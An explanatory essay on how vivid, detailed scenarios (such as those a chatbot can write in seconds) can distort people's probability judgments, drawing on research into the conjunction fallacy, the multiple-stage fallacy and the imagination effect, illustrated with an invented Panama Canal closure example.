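# How detailed scenarios written by language models affect people's sense of probability

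## What happens when a language model writes out a possible future?

A scenario is an ordered account of events that lead to some future outcome. Companies and governments have used scenarios for decades to prepare for futures they cannot forecast. The practice became well known through the oil company Shell. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts that Shell's planners had worked through a story of disrupted oil supply before the 1973 embargo. Psychologists have studied for nearly as long how such stories affect people's sense of what is likely. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write a scenario in seconds for anyone who asks.

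Suppose that in December 2026 a user asks a chatbot how the Panama Canal might close to large ships for a month or more before the end of 2029. The model replies with a chain of eight dated events. The closure is the target outcome, the event whose probability the user would want to know apart from any story that leads to it. The example and its numbers are invented.

| Date | Event | Chance that the story has held so far |
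|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2027 | Panama's rainy season brings much less rain than usual | 80% |
| January 2028 | Gatun Lake, whose water fills the canal's locks, enters the dry season at a record low | 64% |
| March 2028 | The canal authority halves the number of daily crossings | 51% |
| Autumn 2028 | A second rainy season disappoints | 41% |
| January 2029 | Panama City, which drinks from the same lake, begins to ration water | 33% |
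| February 2029 | Street protests push the government to promise households first claim on the lake | 26% |
| April 2029 | The lake falls below the level that large ships need | 21% |
| May 2029 | The authority suspends crossings by large ships for six weeks | 17% |

The last column assumes that each event has an 80% chance once all the events above it have happened. That is generous, since hardly anyone would put a dry rainy season at 80% a year ahead. Each event seems to follow fairly naturally from the one before, but the chance that all eight happen is about 17%, and even the first four together have a less than even chance. For the whole chain to be as likely as not, each event would need a chance of about 92%. At a more cautious 50% each, the chance of the whole chain is about 0.4%.

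### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

The 17% is the probability that the whole story happens as written. The user asked only about the closure, which could happen in other ways. An earthquake might crack a lock gate, a ship might sink in the canal, or the same drought might close the canal without any protests. So the probability of a closure is the probability of the story plus the probability that the canal closes some other way. If the canal closes in 5% of the futures where some part of the story doesn't happen, that adds about 4%, for a total of about 21%.

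A reader halfway down the table probably has yet another number in mind, the probability of a closure given that the early events happen. After two dry years and a halving of traffic, four steps remain, and four steps at 80% each give 41%, before counting any other route to a closure. That figure would be sensible for someone living in Panama in late 2028 under those conditions, but the question was asked in December 2026 and didn't assume them. Readers can easily confuse the two figures because, as Tversky and Kahneman observed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the joint probability of both. They proposed that the higher figure then acts as an anchor and raises people's estimate of the joint probability.

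The gap between the story's probability and the outcome's widens when the steps are less certain. If each step has a 50% chance, the story has a 0.4% chance. With the same 5% for other routes, the closure has a chance of a little over 5%, nearly all of it from routes that aren't in the story.

Traffic through the Suez Canal can be disrupted in very different ways. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that searches systematically for chains of events, and started it from the situation on 1 January 2021. Its scenarios for Suez included both the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea from December 2023. A planner with only one vivid story about a stranded ship would have missed the diversion. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probability by means of scenarios favours outcomes produced by a sequence of likely steps over equally probable outcomes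 that can come about in many unlikely ways.

### The conjunction rule

The whole story can never be more probable than the closure alone, whatever numbers are in the table. This follows from the conjunction rule, which is that the probability of A and B together cannot exceed the probability of A. Tversky and Kahneman call it perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability.

Counting shows why the rule holds. Take 1,000 equally likely futures and suppose that the canal closes in 60 of them. Any future with both a drought and a closure must be one of those 60. This is true whether or not the two events are independent. If droughts occur in 30% of futures and don't affect closures, about 18 of the 60 include a drought. If drought is the main cause of closures, the number may be 50. If the canal never closes without a drought, all 60 include one, and the probability of both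 events equals the probability of a closure. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and P(B given A) is at most 1. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the rule also holds in several alternatives to standard probability theory.

Adding a detail to a story lowers the story's probability, or leaves it unchanged if the detail was certain anyway. Yet people often judge the more detailed version to be more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

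There is an opposite mistake, which is to take the product of the steps for the probability of the outcome. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which makes less than 2% in all. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote, in a passage that Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes, that "we basically got the Republican race wrong". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and on the risks of AI, calls the pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. He finds three faults in it:

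- People multiply the chances that the steps seem to have today, when they should ask how likely each step is in a world where all the earlier ones have succeeded. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is evidently stronger than the forecaster thought.
- They forget that some steps are unnecessary because other routes exist.
- They shy away from figures like 95%, so a long enough list of steps will push the probability of anything towards zero.

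One surprising result does not refute a 2% forecast, since a 2% event happens one time in fifty. Better evidence against the forecast comes from after the fourth hurdle, when Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put it at 74%. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from NECSI, a research institute for complex systems, objects to the assumption of independence and adds that the other candidates faced difficulties too. Arithmetic supports the second point, because if each of the seventeen main Republican candidates had to win six coin tosses, the chance that any of them became the nominee would be about 27%.

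Yudkowsky's harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. He seems right about the method, since multiplying conditional probabilities is valid. Errors come from the numbers people put in and from treating the product as the total probability when it covers only one route. For the canal, the 17% is the minimum probability of a closure, because other routes would add to it.

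### Plausibility, calibration and two scales

Plausibility is how coherent a story is and how well it fits what is known. Researchers' definitions vary, but *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* reports one close to ordinary usage, the degree of fit between a scenario and prior knowledge. Scenario planners use a lower standard. Abdelwahed and colleagues explain that these planners consider a scenario plausible if it can happen, and treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible without ranking them by likelihood.

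Unlike probability, plausibility can be high for several rival stories at once. *Optimizing climate change communication* gives the example that a person can find it plausible both that a changing climate killed the dinosaurs and that an asteroid did. Suppose a reader rates the drought story at 8 out of 10 for plausibility, a story in which new reservoirs keep the canal open at 8, and one in which the rains are normal at 7. Those ratings are reasonable, but as probabilities they would add up to 230% for three futures that exclude one another. Still, people do seem to use plausibility to judge probability. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* quotes earlier work in which Tversky and Kahneman described the plausibility of the scenarios that come to mind as a clue to how likely an event is.

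Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster who gives fifty events a 20% chance is well calibrated at that level if ten of them happen. If only three happen, the forecaster's 20% meant 6% in practice. Calibration is measured over a series of judgments, so the outcome for one canal cannot show whether a reader of the canal story was well calibrated.

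Many of the outcomes that people ask about are improbable, and percentage points can understate changes at the low end. A reader who goes from 1% to 3% has tripled the estimate, yet the change is two percentage points, the same as from 50% to 52%. The difference is clearer in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). With natural logarithms, the step from 1% to 3% is 1.12, and the step from 50% to 52% is 0.08. Someone who began at 50% would have to end at about 75% to move as far in log odds as the first reader. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes a prompt reminding the model that a 10% likelihood is very different from 0.1%, a gap of 4.7 in log odds.

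Researchers also use the log-odds scale to describe how people distort probabilities. *Dissecting Bayes*, an experiment on estimates from small samples, models the distortion as a straight line on this scale. The log odds of a person's estimate equal γ times the log odds of the true probability plus (1−γ) times the log odds of a fixed point. When γ is below 1, estimates are closer to the fixed point than the true probabilities are, so people overestimate small probabilities.

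The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy once the result is known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A reader who gave the canal a 20% chance of closing scores 0.04 if it stays open and 0.64 if it closes. If the true chance is 5%, a reader who says 5% scores 0.0475 on average, and one whose estimate was raised to 20% by a good story scores 0.07. Forecasting researchers like the Brier score because stating the true probability gives the best average score.

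### What is particular to language models

People have always been able to write persuasive accounts of the future, but language models let them do it with much less time and effort. In *Instant Scenarios*, two staff members of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, describe how they prepared for strategy meetings when they had "minutes, not weeks". They gave a model a description of their organisation and its surroundings, asked it for possible disruptions, and then had it combine these into four contrasting, coherent stories with catchy names, correcting it after each reply. They recommended the results for informal discussion among colleagues who know that scenarios are always fictional.

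That condition may hold among professionals, many of whom now use AI to develop scenarios. *AI in Strategic Foresight* (World Economic Forum, 2025) reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries, in which two-thirds used AI in their work and 63% of those users applied it to developing scenarios. The condition is much less likely to hold among the general public. About half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter do so daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) separates prediction, which aims at one likely outcome, from foresight, which explores a range of possible ones. A user who asks how something might happen is asking for foresight but may read the answer as a prediction, particularly when it includes dates.

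According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, a planning workshop produces three to five narratives. A chatbot will write as many as the user wants, at any length and for any premise, including the opposite one. If asked how the canal could stay open through a terrible drought, the model would write that story just as smoothly. When a team of experts spent weeks on a scenario, readers could at least infer that somebody had thought the outcome worth the effort. They can't infer that from a scenario that took ten seconds to write. Good prose is also a poor guide, since scenarios drafted by language models read smoothly but often fail to stay consistent, as Abdelwahed and colleagues note.

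Suppose the user finds the February protests unconvincing and asks why the government would give in. The model adds an election and a rival party that campaigns on water. This makes the step more convincing but the whole story less probable, because the government might have given in for some other reason. Tversky and Kahneman made the same point about an attorney who fills in a guess about motive, which makes the case more coherent even though such additions "can only lower probability". If the user then asks what happens next and gets two more events at 80% each, the probability of the whole chain drops from 17% to 11%. The probability of the closure itself doesn't change. Such a conversation can run for an hour, with the user choosing at every turn which part to make more convincing.

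The arithmetic does not show that such conversations leave people with inflated probabilities. A reader who learns from the story that the canal runs on fresh water from a lake may be right to raise an estimate from 1% to 3%, while another may enjoy the story and not change the estimate at all. The belief shift is the change in a reader's stated probability that the text causes, measured against a comparison group. Judging whether the text distorted the reader's estimate also requires knowing how much of that shift the information in the text justifies. The open questions are whether scenarios written by language models distort people's judgments of probability, by how much, and what would prevent it.

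## Why can a more detailed story seem more likely than a simpler one?

The best-known evidence that added detail can mislead people comes from a question about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

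They attributed this to representativeness, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture or stereotype. Linda doesn't fit the stereotype of a bank teller, but she fits that of a feminist bank teller slightly better. Other students ranked eight descriptions by how closely Linda resembled a typical example of each, and their average ranking almost matched the ranking by probability, with a correlation of 0.98. When the experimenters left out the character sketch and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, nearly everyone followed the conjunction rule.

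Even after the experimenters spelled out the logic by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the plain statement, 57% of students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36% still made the error when they compared the two statements directly. Physicians also made the error, despite their medical knowledge. Across five problems about patients, an average of 91% ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom as more likely than the untypical symptom alone.

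### Causes, motives and forecasts

The Linda question relies on a character sketch, whereas a scenario mostly depends on one event leading to another. Tversky and Kahneman tested causes separately. They told 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey in British Columbia, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55. The second option was chosen by 58%, even though there was no character sketch for it to match.

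Another 90 students saw a version that asked about Mr F.'s heart attack but the age of an unrelated man, Mr G. Both men were chosen at random, so each was equally likely to be over 55, but Mr G.'s age had no bearing on Mr F.'s heart. The error rate fell to 29%. This is the clearest evidence that the causal link matters, because the experimenters removed the link without changing the separate probabilities. However, the link can't explain the errors that remained.

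Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about Mr P., a meek importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked possible findings by likelihood. One group's list said that he had killed one of his employees. The other group's list said that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. The motive rules out killings for revenge or in self-defence, yet 50% of the students who saw it ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr P. was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who didn't see it.

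Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive to a description of an act tends to make the description seem more likely when the motive explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely, and doesn't come to mind as soon as people hear of the act. If readers have already thought of the motive, stating it does little to make the description seem more likely.

The experiments on forecasts are closest to the canal story. In April 1982 the researchers asked 245 students about events in 1983, and in July they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul similar questions. Most of them were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw either the outcome alone or the outcome with a possible cause, and chose one of nine probabilities from "less than .01%" to "50% or more". The students judged the flood in the table below, and the forecasters judged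 the diplomatic break.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause | Rise in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% | 0.35 |
| The USA and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | 1.21 |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% | 0.49 |

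The percentages are geometric means, which average the logarithms of the answers so that a few very high ones don't dominate. In each row, the version with the cause has the higher figure, though it should have the lower one. The professionals' estimate more than tripled, but this was less than one step on the answer sheet, which had no options between 0.1% and 0.5%.

The true inconsistency is probably larger than the table shows. If people think half of all diplomatic breaks would happen without an invasion of Poland, then anyone who gives the invasion and the break together a probability of 0.47% should give the break alone 0.94%, nearly seven times the other group's figure. Tversky and Kahneman make the same argument about people's estimates of how often certain kinds of words occur in a novel.

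They suspected that the effect was smaller for oil because people who imagine a large fall in consumption think of a price rise without prompting. Their findings about motives fit this explanation, which suggests that the riskiest additions to a scenario are causes that readers hadn't thought of but would accept at once.

### What people do with a cause

Anchoring, discussed in the previous section, could explain these results if people anchor on the probability of a break given an invasion. A simpler possibility is that they misread the question and report that conditional probability as their answer.

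Tversky and Kahneman checked this with a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Those students put the combination at 45% on average. A separate group was asked the conditional question, what share of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and said 59%. Since 45% is well below 59%, the students who erred cannot all have been answering the conditional question. They see the gap as a sign of anchoring, in which the conditional figure pulls estimates towards it. But the same gap would appear if some of these students had misread the question and others had erred for another reason, so the test doesn't establish anchoring.

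Resemblance and causation can also combine. In the canal story, a government giving in to protesters matches how many readers think governments behave, and the falling lake gives the government a reason to act.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

Critics have argued for decades that many of these answers aren't mistakes. They suggest, for example, that when "bank teller" appears next to "feminist bank teller", people take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Katya Tentori's review *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning* describes experiments that listed the non-feminist bank teller as a third option, which leaves no reason to read the plain option that way. Fewer people erred than in the original studies, but most still did.

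People may also take "probable" to mean something other than mathematical probability. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) asked 18 students in Munich to solve the Linda problem and then explain "probability" for someone with weak German. Fifteen made the usual error. Only 7 of the students' 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Hertwig and Gigerenzer think people reason sensibly about why the experimenter is telling them so much about Linda. The description would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, so people look for a meaning of "probable" that makes use of it.

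The researchers tested that idea by first asking some participants how well Linda fitted each category, so that the description had already served a purpose when they were asked about probability. Errors fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among participants who were thinking aloud. The researchers couldn't explain why thinking aloud made the drop so much larger. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that people simply cannot see the logic.

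Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated the objection with a bet that avoided the word "probability". A die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and players won $25 if the sequence they chose appeared on successive rolls. Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer one is the shorter one with a green added in front, so whenever the longer one appears, the shorter one does too. The extra green makes the longer sequence a third less likely to start at any given roll, but it also brings the share of greens closer to the die's. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

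Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that players may have thought only the number of greens and reds counted, not their order. In that case the longer option is better, since the chance of two greens in six rolls is 8.2% and the chance of one green in five rolls is 4.1%. The instructions specified that order mattered, though people do skim instructions. A follow-up counts somewhat against this reply. Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students a correct and an incorrect argument about the sequences, and 76% picked the correct argument, which makes sense only if order matters. Most people seem to accept the point when someone explains it, but don't seem to notice it themselves.

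Bets on real future events are more relevant to scenarios. Tentori reviews experiments in which people staked real money on such events, sometimes after a reminder that the bet would pay only if both events happened. The error became less common, but a majority still made it. Charness, Karni and Levin report in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* that small payments made the Linda error significantly rarer than in the 1983 experiments, and that it fell sharply when people could discuss the question in pairs or threes. They doubt that such errors matter much for real economic decisions.

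Another possible reason is that "and" is ambiguous. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" is usually meant for people who are either, not only those who are both. *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (Hertwig, Benz and Krauss, 2008) emphasizes this point, and *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (Tentori and Crupi, 2011) disputes it.

Some of these objections don't apply to the forecasting questions. Nobody saw the two versions side by side, so people had no cue that the shorter one excluded the cause. They answered in percentages, which makes it harder to read "probability" as "plausibility". In Istanbul, people could still have misread "and", since anyone who took the question to mean an invasion or a break would rightly have given a higher figure. The flood question avoids that problem because it described an earthquake "causing" a flood.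 The effect there was statistically clear but the smallest of the three.

### Counting people instead of judging chances

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raises a more basic objection in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991). He argues that most so-called errors of this kind don't violate probability theory, and that researchers see them as errors because they ignore the difference between the probability of a single case and a relative frequency. Some statisticians hold that probability applies only to repeated events, so there is no correct probability that Linda is a bank teller. If Gigerenzer is right, people should give much better answers when asked how many women like Linda are bank tellers.

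People often make fewer of these errors when asked for a count instead of a percentage. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks. 65% gave a higher estimate for the second group, even though it is part of the first. That fell to 25% when the questions asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when people also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a definite number of men helps people picture one group inside another.

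Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed the error to the wording of the question instead. They described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers, how many were feminists, and how many were both. None of 20 participants made the error in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. When they asked for the probability that a woman chosen at random from the 200 belonged to each category, 16 of 24 participants made it. The form of the answer matters too. In earlier research that they cite, the error was about 30 percentage points less common when people estimated probabilities than when they ranked the statements.

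In all these frequency studies, the same person judged both the larger group and the smaller one inside it. Kahneman argued that this reveals that one group contains the other, and that the error would return if separate people judged each group. Ralph Hertwig thought that when the error did return, the ambiguous "and" caused it. The two then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) asked separate groups of participants how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, "bank tellers and feminists", or "bank tellers and are feminists". Kahneman expected the effect to remain, but Hertwig expected the third wording to remove it, because "and are" can hardly mean "or".

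Each was right in some conditions. The effect appeared with both wordings when people also judged one other category, such as high school teachers, and again when they ranked and judged five others. When people judged only Linda's group, the effect disappeared with "and are" but remained with "and". Neither man had foreseen this. Kahneman suggested that people read the wording more analytically when they have only one item to judge. Hertwig replied that the other categories had lowered the estimates for bank tellers, so experimenters could produce or remove the effect by choosing which extra items to include.

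Twenty years later, a much larger study, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), complicated the earlier findings. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 1,032 people online. They left out the extra categories, so their design matches the experiment in which "and are" removed the effect. The table gives the average estimates for Linda, out of 100.

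| Study | Other categories to judge | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

In the large study, both wordings roughly doubled the estimate. This is evidence against the idea that the ambiguity of "and" produces the effect, and against Kahneman's idea that people see through the problem when they judge one item alone. The large study's newer figures deserve more weight because it had about 250 people in each group, compared with fewer than 100 in the second experiment.

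The same participants also read about James, a rebellious man from a bohemian family, and estimated how many people like him were Republicans, or both Republicans and artists. This time there was no effect. The average estimate was 18.4 for Republicans and about 15 for the combination. James may be a weaker stereotype, since participants estimated that 36 in 100 people like him were artists, compared with 58 in 100 people like Linda who were feminists. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

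Frequencies therefore help most when people judge the larger group and the smaller one together. Someone who reads a single scenario sees only the detailed version, so a phrase such as "in 5 futures out of 100" may do little good unless readers are also asked how many of the 100 include the outcome, with or without the details.

### Why some details persuade and others don't

The heart-attack result suggests that not every added detail makes a statement seem more likely, because Mr G.'s age was a detail too. *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori, 2007) proposes that people are responding to evidential support, the degree to which one fact raises the probability of another. Crupi and colleagues think people often judge support soundly and then let it guide their answers about probability. A detail can be very probable even if the rest of the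 story gives it almost no support.

In one of Tentori's later experiments, participants were told that O. has a degree in violin performance and asked whether O. was most likely to be an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. They thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, since nearly everyone owns one. But the violin degree makes music lessons much more likely, and doesn't affect the chance of owning an umbrella. Of the people who mistakenly chose one of the two longer descriptions, 83% chose the music lessons and 17% the umbrella. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79% of the errors were "can ski" and 21% were "has a driving license".

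These results also bear on the noise explanation, in which people estimate probabilities by recalling instances and misread some of them. If they misread 10%, an event with a true chance of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, because the event didn't happen in most of the instances they could misread. A combination with a true chance of 4% gets 13.2%. These averages are so close that random variation will often make the combination seem more likely. If the combination is harder to process and people misread 15% of its instances, its average estimate rises to 17.8%, which is higher than the single event's 14%.

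Noise of this kind could produce many errors even if a good story had no effect on people's judgment. But equal noise should leave the group averages in the right order, so to explain the Istanbul forecasters' answers, the noise would have to be greater for the longer question. Tentori raises another difficulty. Noise models, like several others, predict more errors as the added detail becomes more probable, so the umbrella should mislead more people than the music lessons.

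Evidential support isn't the whole explanation either. In a conversation about a violinist, music lessons are relevant and an umbrella isn't. Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, made the added clause relevant without changing its probability or its support, and errors became more common. A competent storyteller includes details that are both relevant and well supported. If these findings carry over to scenarios, adding protests that follow water rationing should make the canal story seem more likely than adding the probable but irrelevant detail that the canal authority held its regular meetings.

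### From one clause to a page of narrative

The forecasting experiments show that one group of professionals can give a specific future a higher probability than another group gives the broader future that contains it, but they don't show which group was closer to the truth. Suppose a well-informed analyst in 1982 gave a Russian invasion of Poland a 1.6% chance, and a diplomatic break a 30% chance if the invasion happened. The chance of both would be 0.48%, almost exactly what the group that read about Poland estimated. If the analyst was right, the other group's estimate of 0.14% for any diplomatic break was far too low, perhaps because its members hadn't thought of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman allow for either mistake. They say that people overestimate outcomes that fit a good story, underestimate those that don't, or do both. There is a separate dispute about whether the longer question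 gave the forecasters useful information.

The group that read about Poland also judged the invasion and the break together. Nobody asked them how likely a break was for any reason, so the threefold difference doesn't measure a change in how likely they thought a break was. A reader could overestimate the probability of the whole canal story and still have a sensible estimate of the chance that the canal closes.

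The stories were also very short. The Istanbul scenario added one event in a single clause, while the canal table has eight. We can't estimate the effect of eight events by multiplying the effect of one, because each new event might make the events seem more closely connected, or readers might start to notice how much has to go right. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results don't show how common such errors are in general.

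The 2021 replication used only character sketches, so it supports representativeness as an explanation more than it supports causal stories. To measure how a story changes the perceived chance of its outcome, an experimenter has to have people read or imagine the story and then ask them about the outcome alone.

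## Does imagining or explaining an event make it seem more likely?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether imagining or explaining an event makes it seem more likely. In most of these experiments, people who imagined or explained a possible event rated it as more likely than people who did not. When the event is in the future, this increase is called the imagination effect. Some events show little or no effect, and trying but failing to imagine an event can make it seem less likely.

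### Availability and mental simulation

The usual explanation starts from availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind or can be imagined. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, demonstrated it with letters. People find it much easier to think of words that start with K than words with K as the third letter, yet a typical English text contains twice as many of the second kind. They asked 152 people about five consonants that are all more common in third place. Of these people, 105 thought the first position was more common for most of the letters, and the median estimate for each letter was that it appeared twice as often in first place as in third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

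But ease of recall is often a good guide to frequency, because frequent things tend to be easier to recall than rare ones. People can also judge this ease well. In another experiment, people took seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of other categories they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, these estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the numbers people actually named. Errors arise when something other than frequency makes an event easy to think of, just as words are easier to think of by their first letter.

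People can recall few precedents for an event like a canal closure. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that in such cases people try to construct stories leading to the event, and judge it probable if many stories come to mind or a single one is compelling. They later named this process the simulation heuristic. In their best-known example, two men reach the airport half an hour after their separate flights were due to leave. The first man's flight left on time, while the second man's was delayed and left five minutes before he arrived. When asked which man would be more upset, 96% of people chose the second, presumably because they could more easily imagine him catching his flight.

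Tversky and Kahneman also expected a compelling scenario to make other scenarios harder to think of, especially those that end differently. They thought people would favour simple stories in which most things stay the same, like a chess player who plans several moves ahead but treats the opponent's strategy as fixed. These were conjectures in 1973, since all the experiments in *Availability* used questions with a known answer, such as letter counts.

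### Imagining an election, an arrest and cable television

Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance of victory than those who imagined Ford winning did. Because the comparison is between these two groups, it can't show whether both changed their minds or only one did.

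In a second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine either a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its record did not differ. Students who imagined a good season may have pictured the big game and not the number of wins. If so, imagining a scenario may make only the events people actually picture seem more likely.

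Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) studied personal events rather than public ones. People asked to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think that event was more likely to happen to them. Wishful thinking can't explain the result for arrest.

Their best-known experiment concerned cable television, which was then new to many American homes. Some homeowners heard a description of its benefits, while others were asked to imagine enjoying much the same benefits. When the cable company later offered subscriptions, about 47% of those asked to imagine the benefits signed up, compared with about 20% of those who only heard the description.

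That difference is large, but it measures behaviour rather than perceived probability. Imagining evenings in front of the television may have made people want the service more without changing any forecast. The effect also seems unusually large. *From Mentally Doing to Actually Doing* (Ceylan, Diehl and Wood, 2023) combined 237 results from four decades of consumer research, with 40,705 participants in total, and found that imagining a positive experience with a product had only a small effect on behaviour.

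### Explaining a hypothetical outcome

Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977) had already found a similar effect for explanations. Students read the case history of a psychiatric patient and explained an event from the patient's later life, such as a suicide or a campaign for political office. Some believed the event was real until the experimenters told them it was made up. Others knew from the beginning that it was hypothetical and that nobody knew what had happened to the patient later. In both groups, writing the explanation made the event seem more likely. The second group's situation is closer to that of a chatbot user, who knows that the model is inventing the story.

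Explaining an event may make it seem more likely by creating causal links between the facts and the outcome that persist after the exercise. Carroll tested this by asking some of the students to explain the election result or the football season as well as imagine it. Their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. So causal explanation doesn't seem to be necessary for the effect, although students who imagine a victory may well think of reasons for it without being asked.

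Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed this research and proposed a different mechanism. To explain or imagine an event, people temporarily assume it is true and see how well it accounts for what they know. Meanwhile, they frame the problem around that possibility, interpret evidence in its favour and search for more evidence that fits. This makes them more confident in it and less confident in the alternatives. If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, even if the task involves no mental pictures.

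Carroll's results fit both accounts, because imagining and explaining each require people to assume the outcome. On the availability account, a closure comes to mind more easily for someone who has read the canal story. On Koehler's account, that reader has started to interpret the evidence differently, so a news report of a dry September in Panama looks like the first step of the story when it might otherwise have looked like ordinary weather. Both accounts suggest that thinking about other outcomes should reduce the effect, and a later section covers exercises of that kind.

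### Imagining the same event again and again

Repetition seems to strengthen the effect. In Craig Anderson's 1983 experiments, the more often people imagined themselves doing something, such as donating blood, the more they expected to do it. Anderson told participants not to imagine exactly the same episode twice, so they may have thought of another way it could happen each time.

In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had people imagine the same events repeatedly. Thirty students at Boston University each listed 110 people they knew, 110 places they had been and 110 objects. A week later, they were shown 90 random combinations of a person, a place and an object. For each one, they had 12.5 seconds to imagine a meeting within the next five years involving all three. A third of the meetings were positive, a third negative and a third neutral. The next day, the students imagined half of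 the meetings three more times. After a ten-minute break, they imagined all 90 once more and rated how plausible each one was, from 1 to 5.

| Kind of meeting | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 | 0.34 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 | 0.50 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | 0.13 |

Plausibility rose clearly for positive and negative meetings, by 0.72 and 0.89 standard deviations of the individual students' rises. The rise for neutral meetings was small enough to be due to chance. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, a later brain-imaging experiment with 22 people, also found that repetition increased plausibility, from an average of 2.60 to 2.93.

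After a single round, the students rated negative meetings as the least plausible and neutral ones as the most plausible. This order matches what they expected of their own lives. When Szpunar and Schacter asked 15 of them about the next five years, those students predicted that 18% of their experiences would be negative, 38% positive and 44% neutral. After four rounds, the three kinds of meeting had almost the same rating, so repetition had removed a difference that was probably justified.

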